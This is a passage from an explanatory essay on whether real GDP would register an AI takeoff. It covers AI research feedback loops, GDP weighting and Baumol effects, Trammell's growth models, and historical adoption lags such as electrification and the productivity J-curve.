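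Staff surveys can also give much higher numbers. Anthropic's researchers reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this, and also questions how Anthropic converts faster work into faster progress. Its author guesses that overall AI progress would double if people worked about five times as fast, and reads Anthropic's estimate as implying that they would need to work closer to forty times as fast. Because these conversions differ so much, even an accurate productivity figure would leave the pace of progress uncertain.

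### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether the feedback is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. For that, their model requires

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

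They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

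The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity quadrupled over that period, each point added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Even that is below the threshold, and the paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. It concludes that the feedback is not currently self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

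In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. Changing only that input raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to between 7% and 8%, so 9% would be enough. But if AI had only doubled productivity, each point would have added about 4%, which is below either threshold.

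The feedback could also matter without being self-sustaining. At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, which in this model eventually makes algorithmic progress about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as with no feedback. Kokotajlo's scenario requires only that new models arrive faster than the economy can absorb the old ones, so an acceleration that eventually levels off might be enough.

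There are also good reasons to expect the feedback to weaken. AI can suggest experiments quickly, but running them takes computing power, and better models may need more data. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, even perfect code could only double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots picking apples and notes that several observers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

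A METR experiment gives this some support. The Decoder reports that METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR started the AI models from a highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. That starting point makes the test hard, though, and leading laboratories have many less polished systems for AI to improve.

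A lack of money could also limit the feedback, since laboratories need revenue or investment to pay for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the economy might eventually grow too slowly to fund that computing power. But a laboratory's budget can grow a lot without much effect on GDP, especially when investors pay for it in the hope of future profits. So the need for money doesn't guarantee that growth will speed up before AI becomes dangerous.

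The best outside evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. AP (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. Hiring people and buying computers can also speed up development, so this doesn't mean that AI has doubled the speed of research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled how much of the acceleration came from AI.

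## The view that real GDP might not register a takeoff at all

Kokotajlo argues that growth could speed up too late to serve as a warning. Other writers doubt that measured growth has to speed up at all, even if AI eventually does everything people can do. They rely on the weighting effect, in which goods that become very cheap can lose weight in real GDP.

### Apples and brass

US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that figure is much too low. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), he lists things on his desk, such as a laptop, an internet connection and a smartphone with maps of most of the world. He guesses that in 1960 the equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income, if anyone could have made it.

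He explains the puzzle with an economy that makes only apples and brass. Someone discovers a much better way of making brass, so its price falls by a factor of ten and people buy five times as much.

| | Apple price | Apples | Brass price | Brass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 units | $1 | 3 units |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 units | $0.10 | 15 units |

At year-0 prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At year-1 prices, it rises 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. The quantities are the same in both calculations, but brass counts for much less at its year-1 price.

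Wentworth describes real GDP as output valued at the prices of a recent year. The transistors in a computer chip are worth little at today's prices, although they would have been worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices. He concludes that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He expects real GDP to look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because something would remain expensive.

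BEA instead calculates real GDP with chain weighting, which it adopted in 1996, as Wentworth acknowledges. For each pair of periods, it takes the geometric mean of the output ratios at the two periods' prices, which economists call a Fisher index. For apples and brass, this is √(3 × 1.36), so output roughly doubles.

The difference is larger over several years. Suppose brass output is multiplied by five and its price is divided by ten every year, while the output and price of apples stay the same. Chained real GDP then grows as follows.

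| Year | Brass's share of spending at the start of the year | Growth of real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 102% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 41% |
| 4 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 6% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

After five years, chained real GDP is 6.6 times its original level. The increase would be more than 1,500-fold at year-0 prices and only 3% at year-5 prices. An important part of Wentworth's claim is therefore wrong under chain weighting, which counts the brass boom while brass is still a large part of spending. Later price falls don't erase that growth from the series.

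But Wentworth is right about what happens afterwards. In year 10 brass output still grows fivefold, yet real GDP hardly moves, and it never gets much above 7.5 times its starting level. He thinks his conclusion survives chaining over long periods, but allows that very fast progress in one sector can produce "pretty good" growth for a few years. Those few years matter a lot if the question is whether anyone would notice an AI takeoff.

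A fall in price also doesn't by itself reduce a good's weight. Brass loses weight because people buy five times as much at a tenth of the price, which halves their spending on it. If they bought twenty times as much, their spending would double and brass would gain weight.

The same applies to the two-part economy described earlier, in which AI output quadruples every year from a starting share of 1%. With fixed prices, total growth passes 40% in the third year. If the price of AI fell fast enough to keep it at 1% of spending, a Fisher index would show growth of about 4.9% a year for as long as this continued. So forecasting GDP growth requires forecasting both how much AI people will use and how much they will spend on it.

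Measuring GDP at old prices wouldn't solve the problem. Wentworth suggests that GDP at 1960 prices is roughly the right measure of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Philip Trammell disagrees, and imagines that next year someone finds a way to make caviar very cheaply and builds a car that runs on it. Output at this year's prices could rise enormously, though the world would look much the same. The physicist Jess Riedel makes a similar point about transistors. If one cost about $1,000 in 1949 and factories now make nearly 10²¹ a year, today's output at 1949 prices would be worth around 10²⁴ dollars, which doesn't help us judge how much richer anyone is.

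### New and free goods

Smartphones didn't exist in 1960, so an index has no price or quantity from that year to compare with later ones. If someone would have paid $2,000 for a new device but gets it for $500, real GDP leaves out the $1,500 gain. The omission is largest for free software, which has no weight in the calculation because its price is zero.

Brynjolfsson (2025), an economist who studies digital technology, contrasts free smartphone maps with ordinary goods such as cars and haircuts. When people buy more haircuts, GDP rises, and so does consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its buyers and what they pay. When people use free maps more, consumer surplus rises, but they pay nothing extra.

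A project called GDP-B, with B for "benefits", tries to fill this gap by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. Suppose 100 million people use a free AI assistant and would each want $200 a year to do without it. That is a benefit of $20 billion a year, and none of it appears as consumer spending on the assistant.

These surveys could substantially change estimates of AI's benefits to consumers. They would be less useful for detecting a takeoff, since an AI that a laboratory uses only for its own research has no consumers to survey. Trammell thinks that a perfect survey would solve the usual problem of new goods, but that real GDP has a deeper flaw that better measurement can't fix.

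### The Baumol effect

That flaw is closely related to the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet still needs four musicians, as it did two centuries ago, but a farm worker now produces far more food. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to food. If people don't want to replace concerts with extra food, they spend a growing share of their money on concerts, and the slow growth of concerts pulls down the average growth rate.

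Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to automation. They model production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest-improving tasks become "weak links". In their model, automation makes growth accelerate, but very slowly, because the tasks people still do limit output even after machines do most of the others.

Suppose, as a simple case, that production needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI takes over the tasks that used 80% of all labour, at no cost. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, five times as many people do them and output rises fivefold. Output can't rise further until something improves those tasks. A fivefold rise is growth of 8.4% a year over 20 years, or 3.3% a year over 50 years.

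Weak links are a good reason to expect modest growth from partial automation. The usual reply is that sufficiently advanced AI, with robots, could do every task, so no weak links would remain.

### Growth of 1.5% after full automation

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, offers an example in which measured growth ends up slow even though machines can produce everything. It has two goods and a fixed population. People's satisfaction, which economists call utility, is

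utility = ln(quantity of good 1) + quantity of good 2

People value each extra unit of good 1 less as they have more of it, but they value every extra unit of good 2 the same. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2% a year, so GDP does too.

In year 0, when each person has one unit of good 1, a new technology fully automates production of that good and makes good 2 possible. The two goods are equally easy to make, so they have the same price. An extra unit of either is also worth the same at this point, so people have no reason yet to buy good 2.

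For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows at 30% a year, compounded continuously. A second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so people keep buying one unit of good 1 and put all the new capacity into good 2. By year 14 total output is e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67 units, of which 66 are good 2. Good 1 therefore makes up 1/67 of spending.

Then productivity in good 1 starts doubling every year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time good 1's price halves, people buy twice as much of it, so their spending on it stays the same. Its share remains 1/67, and GDP growth is

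(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = about 1.5% a year

| Period | Growth of good 1 | Good 2 | GDP growth | GDP growth if good 2 had never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | Does not exist | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | 0% | Rises from 0 to 66 units | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | Stays at 66 units | 1.5% | 100% |

Good 2 makes everyone much better off but reduces long-run growth from 100% to 1.5%. It is introduced at a price where nobody wants any yet, so the example doesn't depend on failing to measure a new good's benefit at launch.

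But GDP does register the takeoff in this economy. It grows at 30% a year for 14 years, with output doubling about every two years. GDP misses the later acceleration in good 1. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output completes a four-year doubling early on and never doubles within a single year.

### Is it just Baumol again?

Riedel, commenting on the post, thought the result was basically the Baumol effect and had little to do with automation or new goods. To show this, Riedel kept the same utility function but made good 2 available from the start, with productivity growing quickly in good 1 and slowly in good 2. People buy only good 1 until they have enough of it, then start buying good 2. Growth falls from the fast rate towards the slow one, even though nobody has invented or automated anything.

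On this view, the slowdown comes from what people want, and there's no special reason for it to happen when AI arrives. AI would raise productivity as earlier technology did, so past experience would be a reasonable guide. Riedel also doubted that wants would run out in the way such a slowdown requires. If enough people had goals without an upper limit, such as building enormous computers or exploring other galaxies, rapid progress would still produce rapid GDP growth.

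Trammell was willing to call the effect "basically Baumol", but he said that people who cite Baumol to argue for slow growth nearly always have in mind a task only humans can do, and his example doesn't depend on any such task. He also denied that the timing would be a coincidence. Technology that can automate everything would probably change which products people invent, as well as how quickly they make the old ones, and the new products might improve more slowly than the old ones.

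Riedel replied that automation normally means making more of something people could already make, and struggled to think of a product that would be impossible without full automation. Trammell then added "new goods" to the post's title, which was sensible because automation alone doesn't produce the result. The remaining disagreement is about which products AI will make possible and how quickly they will improve, and nobody has good evidence on either.

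### What real GDP would need to measure prosperity

Trammell's August 2026 essay sets out when real GDP does work as a measure of prosperity. Everyone must have the same preferences, and those preferences must be homothetic. This means that if someone prefers one basket of goods to another, they still prefer it when both baskets are twice as large, or any other multiple. Mathematically, some function U describes the preferences and satisfies

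U(k × basket) = k × U(basket)

for any positive k. Rich and poor people then divide their spending in the same proportions. If a poor family spends 40% of its budget on food, so does a billionaire.

Under these conditions, growth in real consumption equals growth in U. Prices reflect how much people value an extra unit of each good, so a good with 20% of spending also accounts for 20% of the effect on U when all quantities grow by the same small percentage. More real consumption is always better, and the order in which goods become abundant doesn't matter.

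Real people don't have homothetic preferences. Elon Musk spends a much smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. When spending shares depend on how much people have, real GDP becomes path-dependent, so its final level depends on how the economy changed along the way as well as on where it ended up.

For example, suppose food makes up 80% of spending and music 20%. People get tired of extra food, so doubling its quantity reduces its share to 60%, while doubling the quantity of music leaves both shares unchanged. Music then makes up 40% of spending when it doubles if food has doubled first, but only 20% if music doubles first. People end up with twice as much of both goods either way, but if the changes happen gradually, chained real GDP rises by a factor of about 2.1 when food doubles first and 1.9 when music does.

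In Trammell's example, food output grows 5% a year, and people can get only so much satisfaction from food in a day. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows 1% a year once they are established. As food becomes plentiful, spending moves to quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music too, but real GDP eventually becomes much lower than it would have been.

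If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall further. People would then have the same food as in a world that never had quartets, but their real GDP would be lower.

### Countries, years and possible futures

The view that real GDP might not register a takeoff seems hard to reconcile with how well GDP usually tracks welfare. In *Beyond GDP?* (2010), Jones and Klenow built a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. It correlated highly with GDP per person across countries, though the differences between the two were often large enough to matter.

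Trammell accepts this correlation and similar ones over time. At any given time, people in different countries choose from roughly the same list of goods, and those in richer countries can afford more of them. The list hardly changes from one year to the next, so a recession leaves people with less of most things. Over a century, people get new goods as well as more of the old ones, so GDP and prosperity both rise.

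All of these comparisons are made within a single technological future. Trammell imagines a sequence of possible goods whose outputs grow at 5%, 2.5%, 1.67% and so on. If people invent the first n goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/n per cent. Each additional invention makes people better off but slows growth, so the best future has the lowest growth. Within any one of these futures, though, people in richer countries still live better than people in poorer ones, and later centuries are still better than earlier ones.

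The sequence is artificial, but Trammell gives two reasons why something like it could happen. With more products, researchers have to divide their effort, so each product may improve more slowly. And new products are expensive at first, so firms make few of them and get less practice at making them cheaply. Still, some new goods improve very quickly. Computer chips, for example, have improved much faster than live music, which is far older.

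*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) shows how steady GDP growth could hide what happens to individual goods. In its model, new goods arrive at a constant rate, each becomes cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people spend only a limited share on very old goods. The economy always contains the same mix of goods at every stage of this life cycle, so measured growth stays constant even though no good's quantity or quality grows exponentially.

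Trammell has a more extreme version in which each good eventually becomes free and unlimited, and people shift their spending to goods that are still scarce. He compares this to books: anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books. In this version, GDP growth stays constant even though the output of one good after another explodes.

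These models support Wentworth's doubt that smooth GDP growth implies smooth technological progress, but they don't imply that AI would leave growth unchanged. If AI made new goods arrive ten times as fast and move through their life cycles ten times as fast, measured growth would also be ten times as fast. Measured growth would stay slow only if AI also changed the mix of goods.

### Measuring welfare through the value of life

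In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) propose the value of a statistical life (VSL) as an alternative to GDP for measuring prosperity. Economists infer the VSL from how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. For instance, if workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job with one more death per 10,000 workers, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million.

Someone who dies loses all the satisfaction they would have had from the rest of their life, including any from free software, clean air or political freedom. The VSL is therefore equal to this lifetime utility divided by the value of an extra dollar. As people become richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and their saving decisions reveal how quickly. If they discount the future by 1% a year and can earn 5% by saving, the value of an extra dollar must be falling by about 4% a year. This gives the formula

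growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + discount rate − interest rate

In preliminary results from March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimated that the American value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. With a discount rate of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. A different VSL estimate gave a fivefold increase, while a conventional calculation based on consumption gave only a doubling.

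The method's great advantage is that it doesn't require a list of every new good or a price index. But its results are sensitive to small errors. If any of the three rates is off by one percentage point, annual growth is off by one point too, and over 84 years the result is off by more than a factor of two. If the correct interest rate is four points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

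The sevenfold estimate also implies that lifetime utility fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread during that period, and they are the kind of new goods the method should capture. Perhaps they did less for people than most technologists think, but the inputs are so uncertain that the decline may not be real.

Changes in attitudes to death could distort the results too. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, a newsletter article by James Pethokoukis, reports that Trammell and Jones acknowledge the value of a statistical life (VSL) might have risen partly because fewer people believe in heaven. They suggest that the VSL could reflect benefits of AI that GDP misses. It might do so over decades, but the data are too sparse and the formula too sensitive for it to give early warning of a takeoff. It also measures how good people's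 lives are, and people could be living very well shortly before losing control of AI.

### How likely is slow measured growth?

Trammell's examples show that measured growth could be slow after full automation, but he doesn't think they make it likely. In the 2025 post he considered it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year, roughly the fastest rate that East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer ones. He called the problem of new goods real and underappreciated, but not a very strong reason to expect slow growth. New goods could even make growth faster if they improved more quickly than the old ones.

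The second half of Trammell's 2026 essay explains why he takes very fast growth seriously. Suppose robots can make everything, including more robots. If each robot can make five robots' worth of output a year and people devote a fifth of output to building robots, the number of robots and total output both double every year, even without further invention. Better robots would raise the growth rate further. He notes that an octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year, which suggests that the limit on reproduction is extremely high. Taken literally, this argument implies growth millions of times faster than today's.

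He considers that a natural central case for a fully automated economy, with enormous uncertainty in both directions. Regulation and slow adoption might hold growth to about 30% a year for a few decades. By the end of that period, output would be hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows what people that rich would want to buy.

He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply stops growth from rising more than tenfold. It could be natural resources, access to unspoiled beaches, historical artefacts or human company. Some of these limits result from how real GDP is calculated. If a government banned renting out beaches, people would be worse off, but real GDP could grow faster because beaches would no longer take up a growing share of spending.

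If nothing in fixed supply holds growth back, he still sees a one-in-four chance that it peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. The total probability of a peak at or below that level is

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

so his median forecast is a peak of about ten times today's growth rate. With world growth at around 3%, that would be 30% a year, enough to double output in less than three years. These are one economist's rough guesses, and he gives no separate figure for the chance that growth stays close to today's rate. But even someone who has argued at length that GDP might miss a takeoff thinks it as likely as not that growth will rise more than tenfold.

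The start of a takeoff would be especially hard for the weighting effect to hide. If output of the goods that make up half of all spending began to grow at 30% a year while the rest grew at 3%, real GDP growth would immediately be about 16%, and it would fall only as spending moved elsewhere. Growth could still be low from the beginning if AI's early gains came in areas that account for a very small share of spending, such as AI research itself, or if people moved quickly to new goods that improved slowly.

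A temporary surge could still mislead a government that treated growth as a measure of what AI can do. Trammell would like legislators to agree in advance on laws that start to apply when an economic indicator crosses a threshold. In his 2025 example, a law that applied only while growth was above 10% would take effect in year 0 and lapse in year 14, just as productivity in good 1 began to double every year.

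## The case for a slow and messy transition

Trammell's examples of slow measured growth mostly begin after machines have taken over production. That takeover could take a long time, because an invention adds little to output until people use it widely. Several writers expect this adoption lag to last decades for AI. One of them, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, finds sustained double-digit growth believable in the long run, but guesses in *Big Tech Transitions Are Slow* (2024), an essay for Roots of Progress, that the transition will take decades.

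Crawford argues by analogy with the steam engine. Farmers still ploughed with horses two hundred years after Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. Early engines were heavy and burned a lot of coal, so they only paid for themselves in a few places, such as coal mines, and each new use required a better engine. Crawford saw the same pattern in the AI of 2024, which was good at writing code and making images but unsuitable for work that has to be reliable. He accepts that transitions have become faster, since agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. Decades would be a natural next step in that series, but with only two earlier cases, years would fit almost as well.

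The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they present this as the median outcome without assigning probabilities.

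### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor break the process into four parts. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In slides of the same title, Narayanan uses software as an example. Language models made AI code editors possible, people then started making simple apps with them, and highly personalised software might come later.

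Laboratories can speed up invention without speeding up the steps that follow, such as adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the transition would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Making a usable product takes longest where mistakes do the most damage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data to improve the software. That process took over two decades because companies couldn't safely put large numbers of cars with unfinished software on the roads.

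Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the disease first. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour for important decisions, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

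Caution is sensible or compulsory in these areas, so they are a poor guide to ordinary office work. The essay also dates from April 2025, before OpenAI's researchers relied on coding agents as heavily as they do now. Better models can make products more reliable, but they don't come with knowledge of how a particular firm works. Much of that knowledge is unwritten, and firms may not want to share the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers will have to learn separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation.

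Many people can also adopt a product without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The same study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%, which is a quarter of the share of hours at each end of the range. At that ratio, an economy that used AI for a fifth of its work hours would be only 5% more productive.

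In a follow-up post from May 2025, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is any threshold of capability at which impacts suddenly arrive. This challenges forecasts that give a date for AGI and assume the economy will change soon afterwards.

### Electric motors in American factories

Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose benefits depended on reorganisation. In most American factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

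Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883 (Warren Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower two years later. At first, factory owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

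Owners then began to use several smaller motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" wasted less power because a department could stop its shaft when it had no work. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting.

The largest gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done. They could also use single-storey buildings with lighter walls, which no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead. Materials moved through the factory faster, and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

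The shift to electric power took more than forty years. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. He imagined an observer in 1900 remarking that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

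The table uses figures Devine compiled in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). The two productivity columns are manufacturing indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
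| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from supplying 5% of the power driving factory machinery to supplying more than half, yet output per hour grew only about 1.2% a year. It then grew about 5.6% a year in the 1920s. A forecast that assumed productivity would rise in step with the number of motors would have been too high for twenty years and then too low in the 1920s.

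Factory owners had good reason to wait, since their old factories still worked and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because regional power companies were no longer regulated by individual towns and could build large, efficient power stations. When conditions for investment improved in the 1920s, firms built new plants around unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor.

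Electricity was only one cause of the surge. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the 1920s were exceptional because these changes coincided with the new factories. The forty-year delay is therefore an imperfect measure of how long reorganisation takes. It also includes the wait for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out.

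### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can even make measured productivity fall at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute this to investment that national accounts measure poorly. A firm that adopts a new technology may have to retrain its staff and redesign its processes. This work has lasting value, as a new machine does, but national accounts don't count most of it as output.

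A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year. For two years, 10 of them stop making goods to redesign how the firm works, which lowers production by $1 million in each of those years. The firm then makes 15% more than it originally did.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
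| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 100 | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |

The firm employs 100 people throughout, so its measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1. In year 3 it jumps by 28%, although the true rise is 15%. Even this 15% partly reflects the earlier investment. If investors need a return of 10% a year on the $2 million spent on the redesign, $0.2 million of the extra output pays for that return. The accounts don't include the redesign as capital, so all of the extra output shows up as higher productivity. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

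Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American data on computer hardware and software. By the end of 2017, their adjusted level of total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official one. If that gap had built up evenly over 20 years, it would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. A J-curve of that size could hide the early stages of a slow transition, but not a rise in growth from 3% to 19%.

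The J-curve also makes disappointing figures hard to interpret. Measured productivity would stay low if firms were making valuable changes that the accounts miss, or if AI weren't much use to them. The productivity figures alone can't separate these cases until the investment either raises output or fails to.

### Sectors that need more than intelligence

Eli Dourado, an economist who works on technology policy, made a different argument for slow growth in his 2023 post *Heretical Thoughts on AI*. Housing, energy, transport and health make up a large part of the economy, and he doubts that they are held back mainly by a shortage of intelligence. For example, an AI might design a better building in minutes, but the builder would still need land and planning permission.

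Suppose sectors like these account for half of all spending and grow 1% a year, while AI raises growth in the other half to 8%. Total growth would be 4.5%, which is excellent for a rich country but far too slow to double output in four years. The Baumol effect could also reduce total growth over time.

Dourado's argument overlaps with Yudkowsky's point about regulation, but it doesn't depend on a sudden takeover at the end. It is strongest where the obstacle is a law that many voters support, and weaker where AI could change the obstacle, perhaps by making robots that build cheaply or by helping officials process applications. Governments could also relax the rules once they saw how much growth they were giving up, though many have restricted housing for decades despite the cost.

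### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The best regular data on American firms come from a survey that the Census Bureau conducts every two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months.

Current adoption figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because the survey question changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. A firm that used AI only for marketing could now be counted as a user even if its use hadn't changed. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption under the old question grew by 68%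 in the year to September 2025. If that pace continued from 18%, about half of all firms would be using AI two years later. Firms' own plans imply a slower rise, and those plans were accurate in the first half of 2025.

Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a more detailed version of the survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used it. But 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption rates don't measure how much of a firm's work AI does, which matters more than whether the firm uses it at all.

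Individuals have adopted AI faster than their employers have. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. Some of these people work for firms that would not call themselves AI users, and many may use it only occasionally. Employees can also use AI for tasks like drafting emails faster without their firm reorganising any work.

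### Uneven progress and reversals

In a messy transition, sectors, countries and tasks change at different speeds, and some go backwards for a time. Electrification was messy in this sense. In 1889, printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of the motor capacity in American manufacturing because they needed clean, steady power. Some older factories kept their line shafts until the 1960s. Comparing the United States with Britain, David and Wright also find differences between countries that lead in a new technology and those that follow.

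Even in the 1920s, the productivity gains were concentrated. Total factor productivity rose by 76% over the decade in manufacturing, 41% in mining and 14% in farming. Across the whole private economy it rose by 22%, or about 2% a year. The aggregate figures show this acceleration, but nothing in them resembles a takeoff in Christiano's sense.

A technology can also increase demand for what it later replaces. Crawford notes that the American agricultural census of 1860 reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" during the railway boom. Trains took over long journeys, but people needed horses to carry goods between the station and their farms or houses. Someone using 1860 sales figures to predict the long-term demand for horses would have expected growth instead of decline.

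AI has had its own setbacks. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. AI's effects on jobs are also uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor report substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, but they say that in most occupations researchers have tested, AI modestly helps professionals rather than replacing them.

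### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a product can reach everyone at once without everyone changing how they work. They are answering the objection that AI is software, and so easier to adopt than electricity was. A factory owner in 1900 needed new motors, cheap power and eventually a new building, whereas an office worker today can open a chatbot on a computer they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But they point out that computers were expensive, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology.

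This reply explains why the lag won't disappear, but it doesn't show that the lag will last decades. Adopters of electricity had to wait for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out, while someone who wants to use a chatbot faces no close equivalent. If those waits caused much of the delay with electricity, AI could spread considerably faster. This applies less to robots and data centres, which people still have to build.

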